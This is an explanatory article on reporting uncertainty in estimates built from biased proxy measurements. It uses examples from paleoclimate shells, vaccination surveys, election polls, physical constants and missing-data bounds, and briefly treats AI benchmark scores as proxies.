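# Reporting uncertainty in estimates derived from biased proxy measurements

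## What a proxy estimate is and how to sort its inputs

A proxy estimate is a value for something that nobody can measure directly, inferred from something measurable. Figures for past climates, unreported crime and the true spread of an infection are proxy estimates. So are many figures about AI systems, because the companies that build them often do not disclose basic facts such as a model's size. A proxy estimate can be no better than the link between the measurement and the quantity being estimated. If that link is consistently biased, more data of the same kind will not correct the bias, and the usual margin of error will not reveal it. A careful analyst therefore starts by listing the evidence and recording what kind of input each item is and what must be true for it to count as that kind.

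### A temperature from a shell

Thermometer records cover only the last few centuries. For earlier times, climate scientists use physical traces of the climate, such as corals, pollen, ice cores, tree rings and lake sediments, all listed in *What Are Proxy Data?*, a guide from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency.

Marine shells are a good example because their chemistry is easy to follow. Many sea creatures build their shells from calcite. Most of the oxygen in calcite is oxygen-16, but a little is the heavier oxygen-18, and calcite takes up more oxygen-18 when the water is colder. A laboratory measures the ratio of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16 and reports its difference from a standard in parts per thousand (per mil). Boudinot and Wilson (2020), in *Does a proxy measure up?*, trace the method to the chemist Harold Urey, who calculated in 1948 that the ratio shifts by 4.4 per mil between 0 and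 25 °C, or about 0.18 per mil per degree. If one shell's ratio is 0.9 per mil higher than another's, it therefore grew in water about 5 °C colder, if nothing else differed.

The target quantity is what one wants to know, in this case the temperature of the water in which the animal grew. The proxy is what one measures instead, the isotope ratio. Urey's slope relates the two, on the assumption that nothing else changed the ratio. According to the US Geological Survey's guide *paleoclimate proxies*, shell isotopes need calibration studies in the modern system to establish how they relate to climate. Anyone who applies the result to an ancient sea assumes that the relation in today's oceans also held there.

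The ratio in the shell depends not only on temperature but also on the seawater's isotope ratio, its acidity and the animal's biology. By Urey's slope, an error of 1 per mil in the assumed seawater ratio shifts the inferred temperature by nearly 6 °C. Growing ice sheets lock away water rich in oxygen-16 and leave the sea enriched in oxygen-18, so an analyst who assumes modern seawater will infer too low a temperature from an ice-age shell.

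According to NOAA, trees grow wide rings in warm years if they depend on warmth and in wet years if they depend on moisture. An analyst who treats ring width as a measure of temperature alone will overestimate temperature in some years and underestimate it in others, depending on rainfall.

### Bias, sampling error and how they add up

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, divides measurement error into a systematic part and a random part. The systematic part stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Its causes can be known or unknown, but a correction can compensate for it only if the error itself is known. The random part varies unpredictably across repeated measurements and is usually assumed to average out to zero.

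Statisticians call the systematic part of the error bias, though JCGM reserves "measurement bias" for an estimate of that systematic error. Bias remains when the analyst repeats the measurement or enlarges the sample. For example, a wrong assumption about the water in an ice-age sea would affect every estimate from a hundred shells collected there. Sampling error comes from observing only some of the cases, and it shrinks as the number of observed cases rises.

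A short piece of algebra shows how the two combine. Let θ be the true value of the target quantity, X the estimate, and E[·] the average over many imagined repetitions of the whole study. The error splits into two pieces:

X − θ = (X − E[X]) + (E[X] − θ)

The bracket X − E[X] is the scatter of the estimate around its own average. The bracket E[X] − θ is the bias, a fixed number. Now square both sides and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because the scatter averages to zero and the bias does not vary. What remains is

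E[(X − θ)²] = (E[X] − θ)² + Var(X)

or, in words, mean squared error = bias squared + variance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the wrong seawater value makes shells read 3 °C too cold on average, and that individual shells scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 2 °C. With one shell, the mean squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, so the typical error is 3.6 °C. Averaging four shells cuts the variance to 1 and the typical error to 3.2 °C. Averaging a hundred cuts the variance to 0.04, but the typical error is still 3.0 °C, and adding more shells cannot reduce it below that.

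An analyst can estimate the variance from how much the shell measurements differ from one another, but can't detect the bias from the shells alone, because all of them share it. To learn about the bias, the analyst needs evidence from outside the sample, such as an independent measurement of the seawater.

### What the intervals mean

Most estimates come with a range, and readers routinely infer more from it than it supports. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, if its assumptions hold, would produce ranges containing the true value in a stated share of repetitions. In the example with a hundred shells, the standard 95% interval extends about 0.4 °C either side of the average.

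The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value over many uses, provided every assumption behind it is correct. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of statistical results, including the belief that a particular published 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Once computed, the interval either contains that value or does not. To attach a probability to one particular interval, an analyst has to add assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand, and the result is called a credible interval.

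Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs I*, a review of methods for clinical trials that are modified while they run, distinguishes nominal coverage, the stated 95%, from actual coverage. The two agree when all the assumptions hold. When some fail, actual coverage can be higher or lower than nominal, and a bias that the interval doesn't account for can make it much lower.

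A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the value of one new case. It is wider than the interval for an average because it also includes the scatter of individual cases. With a hundred shells, the average is uncertain by 0.4 °C either way, but the next shell could easily fall 3.9 °C from it. Quoting the narrower range for a single new case is a serious mistake even with unbiased data.

A milder version of the same confusion concerns repeat studies. Greenland and colleagues consider two independent, unbiased studies of equal precision. The first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate 83% of the time, though many readers would guess 95%. The figure is lower because both estimates vary, which makes the standard deviation of their difference √2 times that of either estimate alone.

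Overprecision means stating a narrower range than the evidence warrants, so that the range contains the true value less often than claimed. The term comes from research on human judgement. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish it from overestimation, which is thinking too highly of one's own performance, and from overplacement, which is ranking oneself too high among others. In a typical experiment, participants give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Across the studies that Moore and Healy cite, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. They add that some ways of asking the question reduce the effect, but that none made people give ranges that were too wide. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, attribute overprecision to people placing too much probability around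 the answer they favour, relative to how accurate they are.

These experiments use general-knowledge questions, so specialists building a formal estimate may err by a different amount. But the experiments do show that feeling a range is wide enough is poor evidence that it is.

### The procedure for sorting

The first stage of building a proxy estimate needs no statistics.

1. Write the target quantity in one sentence.
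2. For each input, decide whether it is a direct measurement, a bound, a proxy with a known direction of bias, or a proxy whose bias could go either way.
3. Beside each answer, record the assumption that supports it.

A usable target sentence specifies the place, the depth, the period, the unit and whether the figure is an average. "The temperature of the sea 100 million years ago" is too vague, because some calcite-building organisms live at the surface and others at the bottom, and some grow mainly in one season. The wording matters because the same input can change category when the target changes. A garden thermometer measures the air temperature in the garden, but it is a proxy for the average temperature of the city, and if the garden is shady, the direction of its bias is known.

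Strictly speaking, nothing measures temperature directly. As Boudinot and Wilson point out, a mercury thermometer registers the expansion of mercury, just as a shell registers the uptake of an isotope. The thermometer's reading counts as direct because its maker calibrated the scale and sealed the mercury in glass, which keeps changes in air pressure from affecting the reading. A gram of mercury on a table would also expand in the heat, but it would show only that the day had probably grown warmer. A "direct" measurement is therefore one made with an instrument whose design removes every known influence except the one of interest. Even then, the measurement depends on assumptions, for instance that the temperature stayed within the range of the scale.

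A bound is an input that shows only that the target lies above or below some value. For example, if a patient is still alive when a medical study closes six years after she joined, her survival time from entry is at least six years. This bound assumes only that the dates are right and the records are hers.

To claim a known direction of bias, the analyst has to argue about the combined effect of all the influences. Ice sheets make ice-age shells read too cold, other things being equal, but a large inflow of fresh water near the site would have pushed the ratio the other way. The entry in the record should therefore read something like "the ice-sheet effect outweighs any local change in the water", which a critic can check, rather than just "ice sheets were larger".

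All other inputs belong with the proxies whose bias could go either way. This is a sensible default, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims a direction. An input in this category is still useful, but it cannot support a claim that the true value is above the estimate, or that it is below.

Urey and his colleagues set a good precedent for the record of assumptions. In 1951 they proposed using the shell method only if the water was known to match the average of the present seas, or if researchers had determined the isotopic composition of both the shell and the water. A reader who doubts a particular temperature knows which condition to examine. If that condition fails, the input moves to another category and the rest of the inventory stays the same.

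### Why a low estimate is not a lower bound

The most common sorting mistake is to treat an estimate that tends to run low as a lower bound. A lower bound L never exceeds the true value θ (L ≤ θ), whereas an estimate X with a downward bias is below θ only on average (E[X] < θ), so individual values of X can still be above θ.

How often they do so depends on the size of the bias relative to the scatter. In the single-shell example, the bias is −3 °C and the standard deviation is 2 °C. If the scatter is normally distributed, the reading is too high whenever the random error exceeds +3 °C, or 1.5 standard deviations, which happens about 7% of the time. With a bias of −1 °C and the same scatter, the reading is too high about 31% of the time.

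The distinction matters when there are several inputs. An analyst with ten lower bounds can keep only the highest, which is still a true lower bound and the most informative of the ten. Doing the same with ten independent estimates that each have a 7% chance of being too high is unsafe, because the highest of them will be too high about half the time.

A police count of burglaries is a proxy with a downward bias, which is easily confused with a lower bound. Many victims never report a burglary, so the count normally falls short of the number committed. But some reports are false, and an officer may file another kind of theft under burglary. The count is a lower bound only if we assume that every recorded burglary took place and meets the definition. The difference may hardly matter for a large city, but it could for one district in one month.

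The lower end of a confidence interval is not a strict bound either. Even when every assumption holds, the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval is above the true value in about 2.5% of repetitions. Writers who use this limit as a bound should state the percentage with it.

Bounds also have a weakness, because they don't indicate how far away the true value is. The patient who survived at least six years may have lived for seven or for forty. Unlike a bound, a biased estimate indicates roughly where the true value lies, and an analyst who learns the size of the bias can correct for it.

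### An existing scheme from the earth sciences

Boudinot and Wilson devised such a scheme after noticing that earth scientists use the word "proxy" for measurements that differ greatly in reliability. They organise it around "confounding causal factors", meaning anything other than the property of interest that affects a measurement's output. For the shell, seawater composition is one such factor.

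They then place measurements along a spectrum according to how the researcher deals with these factors. At one end is the controlled measurement, such as the thermometer, which is designed to shut out every known confounder. Next is the observation-constrained proxy, whose calibration equation includes the confounders. The researcher has measured their values for the case at hand, using another proxy if necessary. An inference-constrained proxy has the same kind of equation, but the researcher must infer the values from similar systems. At the far end, a correlation-constrained proxy relies on an observed correlation, and its calibration leaves out the confounders.

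The same shell can fall into two of these classes. If someone has an independent measurement of the seawater, the shell temperature is observation-constrained. Nobody has one for a sea of 100 million years ago, so researchers have taken an average seawater value for an ice-free world and adjusted it for latitude using the pattern in modern oceans. That inference relies on two assumptions that have no error bars: that all ice-free oceans had the same average value, and that the pattern across latitudes has not changed since.

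Boudinot and Wilson's example of a correlation-constrained proxy is TEX86, a ratio among fatty molecules that certain marine microbes leave in sediment. In 2002 researchers found that the ratio in modern sediments tracked the surface temperature of the water above, and they fitted a regression to convert the ratio into temperature. Researchers later found that the microbes that seemed to make most of the molecules live well below the surface. Studies in different places also produced different regressions, and a different ratio for cold regions. Researchers then showed in laboratory cultures that the molecules also respond to the microbes' energy needs, growth phase and nutrient supply. If nutrients and temperature did not change together in a past ocean, the inferred temperature could be too high or too low.

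Under the framework, researchers should identify a proxy's confounders and test them in the laboratory and in the field. They should include the confounders in a single calibration that holds across places and periods, since needing a new equation for each region is a sign that some influence is missing. They should apply the proxy only within its calibrated range. They should report both the analytical uncertainty, which comes from the instrument and can be quantified using standards, and the potential uncertainty, which is the degree to which something other than the target affects the result. If they can't quantify the potential uncertainty, they can discuss it in words. Practice with TEX86 falls well short of this. Some published temperatures have no error bars, others include only the regression error, and Boudinot and Wilson judge the potential uncertainty to be much higher than the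 literature often reports.

Boudinot and Wilson's scheme overlaps with the fourfold sorting but does not replace it. A controlled measurement is the same as a direct one in the procedure above. The three proxy classes describe how much the researcher knows about the confounders but not the direction of the bias, so an inference-constrained estimate may or may not have a bias of known direction. The spectrum also has no class for bounds. It seems best to use the two schemes together, with the direction of bias as the category and Boudinot and Wilson's class as part of the recorded assumption.

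Their claim that an inference-constrained proxy will always have greater potential uncertainty than an observation-constrained one is also too strong. They argue this from the definitions, on the grounds that a reasoned guess has no measurable error, and do not tally how far each class has missed known temperatures. Since they allow the "observation" to come from another proxy, a poor observation could well be worse than a careful inference. The ranking is only a reasonable first guess about a new proxy.

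### Five inputs, sorted

The table applies the procedure to inputs from five fields. Four of the inputs each fall into a different category, but the fifth, an AI test score, does not yet belong to any. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that such a score is an inference about capability rather than a direct measurement, because wording, settings and context shift the results systematically. Until an evaluator states the assumptions behind the score, it cannot be treated as an upper or lower bound.

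| Input | Target quantity | Category | Assumption to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of a mercury thermometer | Air temperature at that spot and moment | Direct measurement | The seal and the scale are sound, and the temperature is within range |
| Patient still alive six years after joining a study | Her survival time from entry | Lower bound (six years) | The dates and the identity are correct |
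| Police count of burglaries | Burglaries committed in the area | Proxy with a known direction of bias (low) | Unreported burglaries outnumber false and misfiled reports |
| Width of a tree ring | Temperature of that growing season | Proxy whose bias could go either way | Ring width varies with temperature, but moisture may widen or narrow the ring |
| AI model's score on a set of test questions | What the model is able to do | Not yet sorted | Needs assumptions before it bounds anything |

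## Why intervals built on biased inputs come out too narrow

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is centred on the estimate, and its width depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the study. Bias shifts the centre without changing the width, so the interval contains the true value less often than the stated 95%. The shortfall depends on how large the bias is relative to the standard error.

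### Coverage under a fixed bias

Let θ be the true value, X the estimate, b its bias and s its standard error. Suppose that X follows a normal distribution, as averages of large samples nearly do. Then (X − θ)/s equals Z + b/s, where Z is a standard normal variable. The 95% interval runs from X − 1.96s to X + 1.96s, and it contains θ when Z + b/s lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Subtracting b/s throughout turns this condition into

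−1.96 − b/s ≤ Z ≤ 1.96 − b/s

Writing Φ(x) for the probability that Z is below x gives

coverage = Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s)

If an estimate is unbiased, its 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time. This coverage drops to 94% when the bias is a quarter of a standard error, 83% when it is one standard error, and 48% when it is two.

Suppose a poll asks about a question that splits the population about evenly, and its result is 3 percentage points too high regardless of sample size. Its standard error is 50/√n percentage points, where n is the number of respondents.

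| Respondents | Standard error (points) | Half-width of the 95% interval | Actual coverage | Typical error | Half-width needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 91% | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 52% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.003% | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Adding respondents reduces the estimate's typical error from 5.8 points to 3.0, but it makes the interval worse, because the interval narrows with the sampling error while the bias stays at 3 points. The last column assumes an analyst who knows that the bias is 3 points but not its direction. For that analyst, the usual interval is nearly wide enough with 100 respondents, but only about a quarter as wide as it should be with 10,000.

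### An exact formula for non-random samples

The formula assumes b is known, but a real dataset doesn't include its value. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed where the error comes from when the people in a dataset were not selected at random.

Consider a population of N people. Each has a value Y, for instance 1 for the vaccinated and 0 for everyone else, and an indicator R, which is 1 if the dataset includes that person and 0 if not. The dataset holds n people, a fraction f = n/N of the population. The sample average is then the population average of R × Y divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

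sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between being in the dataset and having a high value of Y. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. Random sampling keeps it close to zero. If vaccinated people are more willing to answer a survey, ρ is positive and the survey overestimates vaccination. The second factor measures how much of the population is missing. It is about 10 for a dataset covering 1% of the population, 1 for a dataset covering half, and zero only for a dataset covering everyone. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of Y in the population. It is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question and zero if everyone has the same value of Y.

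The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any dataset in which the recorded answers are true. It also shows that even slight selection can cause a large error. From a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered. The error would be 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. The standard error would be only 0.03 points, so the centre of the interval would lie about 76 standard errors from the true value.

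Another measure of the lost accuracy is the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. It is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which is about 400 for the 2.3 million voters.

Dividing the error by the standard error of a random sample of the same size gives √(N − 1) × ρ. From this Meng derives a "law of large populations", under which the error grows relative to that standard error with the square root of the population. If ρ and f are the same in Wyoming and California, the error in percentage points is the same too. But a 1% sample contains many more people in California, so the usual interval is narrower there and the same error lies further outside it. The table above shows this pattern.

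In Meng's data on the 2016 election, the more voters a state had, the further Trump's actual share tended to lie from the survey's 95% interval. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same tendency in the 2024 election. Errors for Trump exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within two in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming. The pattern was weaker for Kamala Harris.

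Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. Estimating it also requires an outside count of the true value.

### Vaccination surveys with 250,000 respondents a week

In 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected records of the COVID-19 vaccine doses given in the United States, while several online surveys asked adults whether they had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC figure.

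The Delphi-Facebook survey recruited people through Facebook's news feed and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May it overestimated first-dose vaccination by 17 points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos poll had about 1,000 responses per wave and was off by 4.2 points. The Axios-Ipsos 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Household Pulse's intervals missed it in almost every wave, and Delphi-Facebook's were too narrow to see on the published chart.

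In April 2021 the effective sample size of Delphi-Facebook was below 10. A random sample of ten people has a standard error of 16 percentage points on an evenly split question, which is roughly how far off the survey was. By Meng's identity, a 17-point error in a survey of this size requires a ρ of only about 0.01.

Part of the error came from who answered. Adults with no education beyond high school were less likely to be vaccinated, and they made up 39% of the population but 21% of Delphi-Facebook's weighted sample. Delphi-Facebook did not weight its responses by education or race. Household Pulse did, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence played a role, and neither of the two large surveys adjusted for them. They also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March using only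 Delphi-Facebook's variables, age and gender. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook at the time, so recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Question wording may also explain some of the gap, since Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "I have" as one of the answers.

The CDC count has its own errors, mainly from late reports, and Bradley and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming it was off by 5% and by 10%. If the vaccination rate is 60%, a 10% error is 6 points, too little to explain errors of 14 and 17 points. A small sample doesn't guarantee quality either. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined also missed the CDC figure.

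*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that the data defect correlation leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first objection is fair to the extent that "correlation" is not strictly the right name. Bradley and colleagues calculate ρ from the total error, including any effect of wording, and they accept that this makes it a general index of quality. The objection doesn't affect the effective sample size, which depends only on the total error. The second objection is right in principle, since a constant bias cancels when one month is subtracted from another. But the bias in these surveys grew from a few points in January to double digits in May, so both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Their rankings of the states hardly matched the CDC's in March but matched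 much better by May.

Surveys elsewhere had similar errors. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, a survey with a median sample of 25,000 was less accurate than one with 2,700, and that both overestimated vaccination. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and only five of the 34 confidence intervals were compatible with the benchmark. The direction of the error changed during the vaccination campaign. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 gave estimates that were too low, while most of the later ones gave estimates that were too high. An analyst who recorded a downward bias in the inventory of inputs that spring would have had the wrong direction for most of the later surveys.

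### Election polls

Pandemic surveys could be an unusually bad case. Election polls offer a longer record, and they can be checked against the election results. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues collected 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The root mean square error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins implied.

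| Office | Typical error (points) | Error expected from random sampling | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Average size of the bias shared by an election's polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Over all the elections together the polls favoured neither party. The bias went one way in some races and the other way in others, so the formula for a fixed b needs a small change. If the additional error varies from case to case around zero with standard deviation B, the total error has standard deviation √(s² + B²), and

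coverage = 2Φ(1.96s/√(s² + B²)) − 1

For Senate polls, s is 2.0 and the total is 3.7, so the formula gives 71% coverage, close to the observed 73%. For presidential polls it gives 88%, which matches the observed figure. The additional error is therefore about the right size to explain the missing coverage.

Bias accounts for only part of this error. Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others, which increases the sampling error, but many ignore this when they calculate the margin of error. Accounting for it would raise the standard error of some leading polls by about 30%. To separate bias from variance, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a model that allows all the polls in an election to share a common error. The last column shows the results. The split depends partly on how they set up the model. For example, it counts an individual firm's habitual lean as variance rather than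 bias.

A shared bias is plausible because polling firms miss the same kinds of people and predict turnout in similar ways. Late changes of mind are a less likely explanation, as the typical error was about the same a month before the election as a week before. Averaging many polls does not remove a shared bias. Biases in different races in the same state were also correlated (0.39 to 0.50). Shared bias mattered in 2016, when Trump beat the forecasts of the popular vote by only about 2 points but carried nearly all the swing states. The day before the election, the *New York Times* had put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 85%.

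### Physical constants and laboratory measurements

Pollsters can't control who answers the phone, but even physicists, who control nearly everything in their laboratories, have underestimated their errors. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error either had estimated. The laboratories often estimated their errors from repeated readings under carefully controlled conditions, which show the scatter within one laboratory but not its bias.

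In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements of the fundamental constants, along with their recommended values, and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They add that estimating a possible systematic error always involves some personal judgement, and they compare their results with psychologists' findings on overconfidence.

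In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) tested whether this extends beyond the constants. He gathered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the two reported standard uncertainties. If researchers had estimated their uncertainties correctly and the errors were normal, 95% of these ratios would be below 1.96.

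| Data | Pairs differing by more than 2 combined uncertainties | By more than 5 | Ratio below which 95% of pairs fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

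The uncertainties would have to be 1.8 times as large in medicine, twice as large in nuclear physics and 3.7 times as large for the constants to contain 95% of the differences. The row for the constants is based on only seven quantities, including Newton's gravitational constant, whose measurements are known to be inconsistent. The disagreements are less extreme without it.

Multiplying every uncertainty by a constant does not account for the rare large errors. With the medical uncertainties widened by a factor of 1.8, a normal distribution predicts that about two pairs per hundred million will disagree by more than ten times the original uncertainty. The observed rate is three per thousand. Except in the comparisons between laboratories, the middle of each distribution is about as wide as the reported uncertainties imply, and most of the excess disagreement is in the tails. An analyst who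 needs a 99% or 99.9% range therefore cannot get it by widening a 95% range as if the errors were normally distributed.

Bailey's method compares measurements with each other and not with the truth, so it cannot detect an error they share. He also found that physics measurements published closer together in time agree better, which suggests that earlier results or common methods influence later ones. For example, measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 agreed on a value 17 km/s below today's. His ratios therefore probably understate how far measurements are from the true values.

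Large disagreements were much rarer when Bailey looked only at measurements of physical standards, such as length and mass, from six experienced national laboratories. The same laboratories did no better than others on chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon. It seems that skilled people can estimate their uncertainty well when they have nearly complete control over what they measure, but people who use a proxy seldom have that control.

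### Omitted errors and unreported analyses

Most of these intervals are too narrow because the people who calculated them left out some sources of error. *Survey Statistics* (2026) lists the assumptions behind an idealised margin of error for a poll: that no part of the population is out of reach, that people who decline to answer are like those who answer, that the questions measure what they should, and that the statistical model is right. Each assumption can fail, and no general formula gives the resulting error, whereas sampling error can be calculated from the number of respondents. So pollsters publish the sampling error and mention the other errors in words, if at all.

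Leaving out a source of error is equivalent to setting it to zero, which is about the only value the analyst knows is wrong. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If sampling contributes 2 points and an omitted source contributes 3, the total is 3.6, so a published margin that includes only sampling error is little more than half as wide as it should be. Even a crude guess for the omitted source, anywhere from 2 to 4 points, would give a total between 2.8 and 4.5, which is much closer to 3.6 than 2 is.

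Intervals can be too narrow because they leave out errors that nobody thought of. During the first five years of the LEP particle collider near Geneva, physicists measured the mass of the Z boson without allowing for the effect of local trains. Bailey recounts how better monitoring then revealed unexpected variations in the accelerator's magnetic field, which investigators traced to current leaking from an electric railway and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe. Researchers look for such effects by changing the conditions and checking whether the result moves, but Bailey points out that they are unlikely to notice a shift smaller than the uncertainty they already expect. The errors that these checks miss may therefore be about as large as the stated uncertainty, and a bias of one standard error reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 83%.

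Arithmetic can narrow a range too, as when an analyst multiplies several bounds together as if each were a measurement.

Choosing among results also makes intervals too narrow. Suppose an analyst makes several unbiased and independent estimates and publishes the highest with its ordinary 95% interval. With k estimates, that interval contains the true value with a probability of about 0.975 to the power k, which is 88% for five estimates, 78% for ten and 60% for twenty. Different analyses of the same data are not independent, so the probability falls less in practice, but readers cannot calculate it unless they know how many analyses there were and how the analyst chose among them. This can happen without dishonesty if the analyst keeps adjusting the method while the answer looks wrong and stops when it looks right.

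Repl
ications in psychology provide some evidence of the combined effect. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Bailey could compare the original and the replication in 87 of them, and 27 pairs (31%) differed by more than two combined uncertainties. Selective publication combined with heavy tails like those in the medical data would produce the two most extreme disagreements, but selective publication of normally distributed results would not. Differences between the groups of participants may also have contributed.

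### How well people judge their own uncertainty

An analyst who decides to include the omitted errors usually has to estimate them by judgement, and people tend to overestimate how precise their judgements are. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, participants' 90% ranges contained the true value less than half the time. If errors are roughly normal, a range must extend 1.64 standard deviations either side of the estimate to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, but only 0.67 to have a 50% chance. The participants' ranges were therefore at most about 40% as wide as they should have been.

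Some of this could be a statistical artefact. People vary in how wide they make their ranges, and making a range too narrow lowers its chance of containing the true value by more than making it equally too wide raises that chance. Suppose someone's 90% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. The narrow ones contain the true value 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an overall rate of 79%. This person would look overprecise without any general tendency to give narrow ranges. Still, the effect is too small to explain the experimental results. It would lower the rate to 50% only if half the ranges had no width and the rest were twice the correct width.

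The form of the question is a more serious possible explanation, since it affects how overprecise people are. A low success rate under one format is not a fixed property of the person, so it should not serve as a universal correction factor. But if the format were the whole explanation, we would expect some formats to produce ranges that are too wide, and Moore and Healy found none.

Experimenters may also prefer questions with surprising answers, which would make almost anyone's ranges look too narrow. That objection applies less to the historical record of the physical constants, because no experimenter chose them for their surprising values. The record cannot show how much of the shortfall came from judgement and how much from errors nobody could have foreseen, but in both cases the published uncertainty was too small.

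## Working with inputs that are only bounds

If an error's size is unknown but its maximum is known, the analyst can report every value of the target that remains possible, rather than using judgement to allow for the error.

Suppose that a team wants to know how often a system succeeds at some kind of task. It can score 80% of the cases, and 70% of those are successes. The other 20% have no score because their records are incomplete. Let λ be the unknown success rate among the unscored cases. Then

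overall rate = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × λ = 0.56 + 0.2λ

The overall rate is 56% if every unscored case failed and 76% if every one succeeded. Adding cases does not narrow this range if a fifth of the new cases also lack a score.

### The identified range

The range from 56% to 76% is the identified range, the set of target values that would remain possible even with unlimited data of the same kind. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formally separating identification problems from sampling error in 1949. Koopmans asked what an analyst could infer from perfect knowledge of how the observations are distributed. Any uncertainty that would remain despite that knowledge is an identification problem, and only better data or further assumptions can reduce it.

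Manski proposed this kind of worst-case bound in 1989. For a success rate, its width equals the share of missing cases (20 percentage points in the example), regardless of the outcomes in the observed cases.

The method needs an outcome with a limited range to bound an average on both sides. If a fifth of people do not report their income, the missing incomes could be arbitrarily high, so average income has no upper bound. The population median must still fall between the 37.5th percentile of the observed incomes, if all the missing incomes lie below it, and the 62.5th, if they all lie above it.

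*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark of how language models reason about preferences, reports lower and upper figures for accuracy to account for unfinished answers. Of 8,640 intended responses, 185 hit a length limit. The lower figure counts all 185 as wrong and the upper figure counts them all as right, a difference of 2.1 points. According to the paper, this range is not a confidence interval because it leaves out sampling error. The benchmark also scores groups of related tasks, where a group succeeds only if every answer is right. A missing answer therefore leaves a group unresolved only if all the observed answers in that group are right.

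### How assumptions narrow the range

To get a narrower range from the same data, the team has to assume something about the unscored cases.

| Assumption about the unscored cases | Their success rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 56–76% |
| They succeed no more often than the scored cases | 0–70% | 56–70% |
| Their success rate is within 10 points of the scored cases' rate | 60–80% | 68–72% |
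| They succeed exactly as often as the scored cases | 70% | 70% |

The usual reason for the assumption in the last row is that scores are "missing at random", which here means that whether a case lacks a score is unrelated to whether it succeeded. Anyone who drops the unscored cases and reports 70% as the overall rate has assumed this, perhaps without noticing. Manski considers the assumption highly credible in an ideal randomised experiment, where chance determines which outcomes researchers observe, but rarely elsewhere. In this example, it would fail if long and difficult cases were more likely to leave incomplete records.

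Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". The law applies to two assumptions only when one implies the other. For example, "exactly as often" is stronger than "within 10 points", so it gives a narrower and less credible answer. But neither "no more often" nor "within 10 points" implies the other, so researchers have to judge how credible each one is.

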